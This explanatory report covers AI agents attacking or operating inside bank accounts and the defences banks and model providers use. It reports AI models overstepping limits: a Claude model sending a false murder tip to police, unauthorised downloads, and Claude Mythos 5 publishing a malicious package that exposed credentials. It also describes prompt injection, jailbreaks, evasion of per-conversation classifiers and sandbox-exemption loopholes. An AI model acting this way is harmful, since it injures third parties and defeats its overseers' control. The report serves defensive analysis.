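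Anthropic responded to cases of unwanted behaviour by its agents by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of monitoring and controlling the agents, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. In one case, a Claude model sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. Anthropic found the new cases in a review that began in July, so it evidently hadn't spotted all of this behaviour as it happened.

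According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, at least where a test could have stated which systems and actions were allowed. But real users give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

Switching off the connection is a much blunter measure, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will try. It would have stopped both the false tip and the unauthorised downloads. However, offline tests can't fully show how a model behaves on the live web, where many customers will use it. A compromise would be to give test agents realistic copies of websites and allow live access only for tests that need it, through a proxy that someone monitors.

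### Permitted sites, necessary access and unsandboxed attackers

An allowlist controls where a program connects, but not what it does there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub, where anyone can store code, may give an agent a way to leak data. The proxy would allow the connection because the site is approved. If it doesn't decrypt the traffic, it can't distinguish an agent downloading a program from one uploading the bank's customer list.

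Code registries carry a similar risk. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on Python's real public registry. Android Authority reported that the package stayed online for about an hour, ran on 15 systems and exposed a security company's credentials. The model had open internet access, but an allowlist might not have helped, because coding agents often need access to that registry. A company can reduce the risk by running its own copy of the registry that lets agents download packages but not publish them.

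The access an agent needs also depends on its job. A coding agent may need only a dozen approved sites. An agent that compares branch opening hours at several banks has to contact all of them, and a general browsing assistant can't have a complete list of sites in advance. OpenAI's own rules for Codex allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. For a browsing assistant, that could mean asking for approval at nearly every new site, so a provider may prefer to allow most of the web and rely on limits for each destination.

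Every exception to a sandbox weakens it a little. If a developer exempts a database program from Claude Code's sandbox, that program runs with the developer's full access to files and the network. If the agent can also edit a script that the exempted program runs, it can influence what happens outside the sandbox. Exempting one specific command is therefore safer than exempting a whole program, and approving one site while keeping the command in the sandbox is safer still.

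Someone attacking a bank won't run their agent in a sandbox that blocks access to the bank. Michael Morgenstern, a partner at the consultancy DayBlink, told Sabin that none of the attacks by these test agents are new, but that "a single person with AI can run them at scale". If the attacker also controls the network connection, only the model's provider and the systems that receive the requests can stop the agent.

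## What the bank and the model provider can do

After an attacker removes an agent's own limits, the bank can still decide which of the agent's requests to answer. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the model's provider can also cut off its access.

### A request's path through the bank's defences

An attacker who has stolen a customer's password might use an agent to log in and send the customer's savings abroad. The attacker might also use it to flood the bank's website with traffic or look for a way into its internal systems. The bank has several layers of defence against these attacks.

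The outermost layer of defence is traffic filtering, which banks commonly buy from a specialist company. The company receives the bank's traffic at data centres around the world, so a flood from a million hijacked devices is split among them instead of arriving at one connection. If 300 data centres equally shared an attack as large as the record of 31.4 terabits a second, each would handle about 105 gigabits a second. The filters discard traffic that no real browser would send, and they answer many requests for public pages from stored copies. The bank's own servers should refuse connections that don't come through the filter, or an attacker could go around it. Filtering does almost nothing to stop the theft, which might take only a dozen requests.

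The bank can also limit the number of requests it accepts from each device or network address. This works well against a single fast machine, but less well when many people share an address. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* that the bot-detection company DataDome found that 99.3% of a sample of requests from Meta's AI assistant, Muse, came from cloud servers and similar infrastructure. A bank that blocks one of those addresses may shut out many honest customers along with one attacker.

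A per-account limit counts attempts on one customer's account from any IP address. EU payment rules require banks to block further attempts, at least temporarily, after no more than five failed logins in a row. An attacker who already has the password and gets five guesses at a six-digit one-time code has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. Having an agent write a better guessing program doesn't improve those odds.

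But the attacker may have passwords for many accounts. With 10,000 accounts, five guesses on each would succeed 0.05 times in total on average. If each block lasts only an hour, the attacker could repeat the guesses 24 times a day and expect 1.2 successes. The bank therefore also needs to count failed logins across all its accounts.

Bot detection looks for signs that a program, not a person, is using the website. Many systems do this with a script that runs in the visitor's browser, so an agent that contacts the server without running the script can escape notice. Fingerprint, another company that sells detection, surveyed 300 leaders of US financial firms. Abu-Fadel reports that 61% said their firms still relied on scripts or similar code in their apps, and only 26% had a full view of the traffic that bypassed that code.

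Even if the bank could detect every program that visits its site, it would still have to decide which ones to allow. More than half of the traffic to sites on Cloudflare's network is automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), and some of it, such as visits by search engines, is welcome.

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and it is the first layer likely to stop the theft. Its strength depends on where the second proof comes from. Akoya (2026), which promotes a managed connection for sharing bank data, warns that an agent with access to a customer's email or texts may be able to supply that proof. An outsider who redirected the customer's assistant with a prompt injection could then pass both checks.

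A confirmation in the bank's app on the customer's phone is safer, as long as the agent doesn't also control the phone. For most online payments, EU rules require the bank to tie the confirmation to the amount and the recipient. If the customer confirms a €40 gas bill, an attacker can't use that confirmation for a €4,000 transfer.

Internal systems don't need to accept connections from the public. For example, an allowlist of addresses kept BabidiGhost's agent out of 49 bank systems. The method fails if an attacker takes over an approved machine, and it protects only the systems the bank applies it to.

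The last layer is to check every transaction on the bank's own servers. The bank's app may hide other people's accounts from a customer, but an agent can send requests without using the app. The server therefore has to check that the logged-in customer owns the account, that the payment is within the limit, and that no required step was skipped. It can also delay a large payment to a new recipient. These checks can't detect a thief who has logged in as the customer and makes a small, ordinary-looking payment.

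| Layer | Effect on floods | Effect on intrusion | Must the bank recognise an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic filtering | Strong | Weak | No |
| Limits per client and per account | Strong against a few fast machines | Slow down guessing | No |
| Bot detection | Helps to sort traffic | Helps, but misses some agents | It must at least recognise a program |
| Multi-factor login | Keeps strangers away from costly requests behind the login | Strong, unless the agent can get the second proof | No |
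| Address allowlists | Help to protect internal systems | Strong for internal systems | No |
| Checks on every transaction | Weak | Strong against requests that break a rule | No |

Most of these layers work the same way whether or not the attacker uses AI. Routine maintenance also helps. Sabin lists closing exposed services, replacing leaked credentials and patching known flaws among the measures that make agents' attacks harder.

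### Customers' agents inside bank accounts

The theft becomes harder to spot if honest customers also let AI assistants log in for them. A customer might ask an assistant to pay a bill. A malicious web page might trick the same assistant into paying a criminal, or a thief might run another copy of it with a stolen password. In each case the bank receives the right password and a payment order, and it can't tell from the request whether the customer wanted the payment.

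In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, Mills (2026) wrote that major US banks had found third-party agents operating inside customers' accounts without the banks' permission. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' guidelines forbid. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access on its own.

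Several banks had already announced restrictions. On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't let "just any outside agent" in (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Citi and Bank of America made similar decisions (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The brokerage Charles Schwab lets outside models look up balances through a dedicated connection but not move money, according to a Chinese news report (金融界, 2026, *划清界限*).

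| Firm | What it restricts | Access it still offers |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Agents that log in with customers' credentials | Data sharing through open-banking providers, with the customer's consent |
| Citi | Agents that log in or make transactions | Read-only data through certain open-banking providers |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to customers' deposits, while it works out who is liable | Not stated |
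| Morgan Stanley | Third-party agents on its platforms | Not stated |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents | Balances and research through a dedicated connection |

The evidence that agents have acted on their own inside accounts is weak. Mills relied on unnamed sources and didn't say how many cases there were. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed any rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said the brokerage had blocked "not many" agents, according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Neither news report describes a customer losing money. The banks' inability to tell agents apart is a better reason for concern, because it would persist even if every agent so far had behaved well.

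Shared passwords also make it unclear who pays for a mistake. A person in the industry told Dunya News that a bank can't treat a transaction as unauthorised if the customer shared their login. The customer might then bear the loss even if a prompt injection caused the payment.

Programs that pretend to be well-known assistants add to the confusion. In Fingerprint's survey, 79% of respondents said they had detected malicious bots posing as legitimate AI assistants or search crawlers. Although 95% were confident that they could tell the difference, only 45% reported detecting and stopping impostors in real time. Fingerprint profits from doubts about existing detection, but the gap between these two figures is large enough to take seriously.

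### Signed requests

A program normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces this with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, gives a simpler account. Applied to a bank, it works like this:

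1. The company that runs the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts the bank, its software uses the private key to sign certain parts of the request. It adds the signature, an expiry time and the web address where the bank can find the public key.
3. The bank fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has already stored.
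4. It checks the signature. If the signature is valid, someone who holds the private key signed the request.
5. The bank decides whether to accept the request, for example by comparing the web address with an allowlist.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that the customer authorised the payment. Meunier and Major leave those questions to the receiving website. If a customer jailbreaks Muse, or a web page injects instructions into it, Meta's software can still sign the requests correctly.

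The draft also lets an agent sign only the name of the website it contacts and the address of its keys. Anyone who obtained a signed request could then attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expired. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. The amount and recipient of a payment are usually in the body of the request, which an agent doesn't have to sign. A bank that wants to accept payments from these agents should require them to sign the body too, and to use a much shorter expiry time.

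An attacker can also leave out the signature. The bank can't reject every unsigned request, because people using ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. The attacker could also sign with a new key published on a new website. Web Bot Auth therefore helps the bank let known agents in, but it can't detect an attacker's agent that poses as a person.

Adoption of the protocol has only begun. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working draft on 1 September 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October. The DataDome researcher who noticed this saw relatively few signed requests and said websites still needed other ways to detect agents.

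A signature also identifies the service, not the person using it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this loss of visibility. If a million customers use the same assistant, a bank that blocks its signature shuts all of them out because of one attacker. One remedy is a "hashed user ID", a scrambled code that stands for one user of the assistant. According to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, it lets a website act against a single account. The bank could also pass the code to the assistant's provider, which could investigate that user.

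Identification still wouldn't show whether the customer had agreed to the action. According to Hong, Meta and the AI company Sierra are developing a protocol called Poppy that covers how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. The bank would still have to check that permission somewhere a compromised agent couldn't fake it, such as in the bank's own app.

### The cost to customers' choice

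Critics of the banks' restrictions can point out that customers may have good reasons to use an agent, and that banks have a financial reason to stop them. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest. An assistant that automatically moved a customer's spare \$10,000 into an account paying 3.3% would earn them an extra \$320 a year. In a report summarised by Albu, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimated that paying 3% on non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo \$47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

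The security problem is real despite this motive. An agent with a customer's password can do nearly everything the customer can, though it may need only to see the balance. Banks can reasonably refuse agents that log in this way, but refusing every agent under any conditions is harder to justify. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* expresses hope that banks will stop short of a full ban. Banks may also lose business if their blocking is too strict. In Fingerprint's survey, 40% of respondents said their main fear was losing customers by accidentally blocking legitimate assistants.

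A ban could also backfire. Akoya argues that if a bank offers agents no official route, customers may hand over their passwords and let the agents impersonate them. Akoya wants banks to adopt such a route, but its argument holds if some agents get past the bank's detection.

Some firms already offer agents limited access. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money, according to Hong. The brokerage Robinhood keeps an agent's money separate from the customer's other funds, sets limits and provides a switch to stop the agent, but the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An expert in that article advises banks to send all agents through one controlled "choke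 point".

Giving the agent a separate account also limits the loss. If the customer puts \$500 in it and the agent can't borrow or reach other accounts, a jailbreak or prompt injection can cost the customer at most \$500. The bank can apply permission scopes and rate limits to the agent's access without guessing whether each ordinary login comes from a person.

### Regulators

US regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to Albu's summary of a Financial Times report. Officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the growing use of agents, but the Fed declined to comment.

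In August the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved towards a rule that would let banks charge other firms for access to customers' data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). High fees might make the official route less attractive to agent companies and encourage password sharing.

California is examining whether major banks unfairly make customers liable for losses when the customers let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers cited in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* also expect disputes and say that agents could test the limits of existing consumer protection law.

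South Korea's regulator took the most direct action against attacks, ordering financial firms to inspect every system that outsiders could reach. Elsewhere, general security rules already apply to attacks by agents. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to report major computer incidents and the more important banks to undergo realistic attack tests at least every three years. Since November 2025, New York's financial regulator has required the firms it supervises to use multi-factor login for almost everyone who accesses their systems. That kind of rule covers the neglected supporting systems through which attackers got into the Korean banks, even though it doesn't mention AI agents.

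### Monitoring, bans and revoked keys

The provider of a commercial model receives the attacker's instructions to the model, which the bank doesn't see. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time may miss an attack split into harmless-looking tasks, as in the espionage case Anthropic reported. The provider can also monitor the whole account and combine weak signs of an attack across conversations.

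Suppose a monitor flags 1% of an honest customer's sessions and 10% of an attacker's. A single flag means little. Over 200 sessions, though, the honest customer would collect an average of two flags and the attacker 20. If the flags were independent, reviewing every account with at least ten would catch more than 99% of such attackers and fewer than one in 10,000 honest customers. (These rates are invented.)

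Real flags aren't independent, because a professional security tester will set them off regularly. An attacker may also use several accounts, each with too few flags to stand out. The provider then has to connect the accounts, for example through payment details or repeated instructions.

When the provider is confident that an account belongs to an attacker, it can ban the account or revoke its API key. The agent's next request to the model then fails, so the agent can't choose further actions. But programs the agent has already planted can keep running, as they did in the BabidiGhost case, and the attacker can look for another key. If the revoked key was stolen, an honest customer's software usually stops working too.

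#### How fast providers have acted

Anthropic banned accounts over about ten days as it worked out the extent of the espionage operation. By then the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

The BabidiGhost case went worse, because the provider revoked the key 29 days after the earliest evidence of the operation, and the operation still continued. Over the 41 days that the evidence covers, the agent took over an average of about 27 dashboard servers a day. Stopping it sooner might therefore have spared dozens of victims for each day saved, although the takeovers probably weren't spread evenly.

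These two cases show that a ban can come too late for the first victims, but not how quickly providers usually act, because most attackers banned on their first day go unreported. Providers could respond faster by automatically pausing an account at the first strong sign of an attack and reviewing it afterwards. False alarms would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If the account runs a bank's support chatbot, the provider might pause only the risky tools so that customers still get answers.

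#### Verified access for security work

When a user claims, as the Korean attacker did, that the work is a penetration test, the model can't easily check. The provider can use a verification programme, such as Anthropic's for its Mythos models, to establish who the tester is and who employs them before it relaxes the model's safeguards.

The provider can reduce the risk from stolen logins by requiring a physical security key and limiting each tester to systems that their client has proved it owns. A stolen account would then be much less useful for attacking other banks. Monitoring is still necessary, because an employee with genuine access might misuse it.

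### Open-weight models

If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, there is no account to monitor, no key to revoke and no provider to check the user's identity. If the developer later adds a safeguard, the attacker can keep using the old copy.

The attacker may still depend on a company for computing power, because large models need expensive processors that many people would have to rent. The hosting company can close an account after a complaint from a bank, but it may not know what its customer is running. Smaller models can run on a personal computer, though they are likely to make more mistakes on long tasks.

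Open weights also weaken a developer's ban on an attacker who doesn't own suitable hardware. BabidiGhost's operator and the Korean attacker both used models from DeepSeek, which has published the weights of many of its models. Any company with enough processors can offer such a model to the public, so an attacker who loses access through one company can sign up with another.

Developers have the most control before they publish a model's weights, because they can't recall copies afterward. Before release, they can test how well the model carries out attacks with its refusals removed, and withhold the weights if it proves too dangerous.
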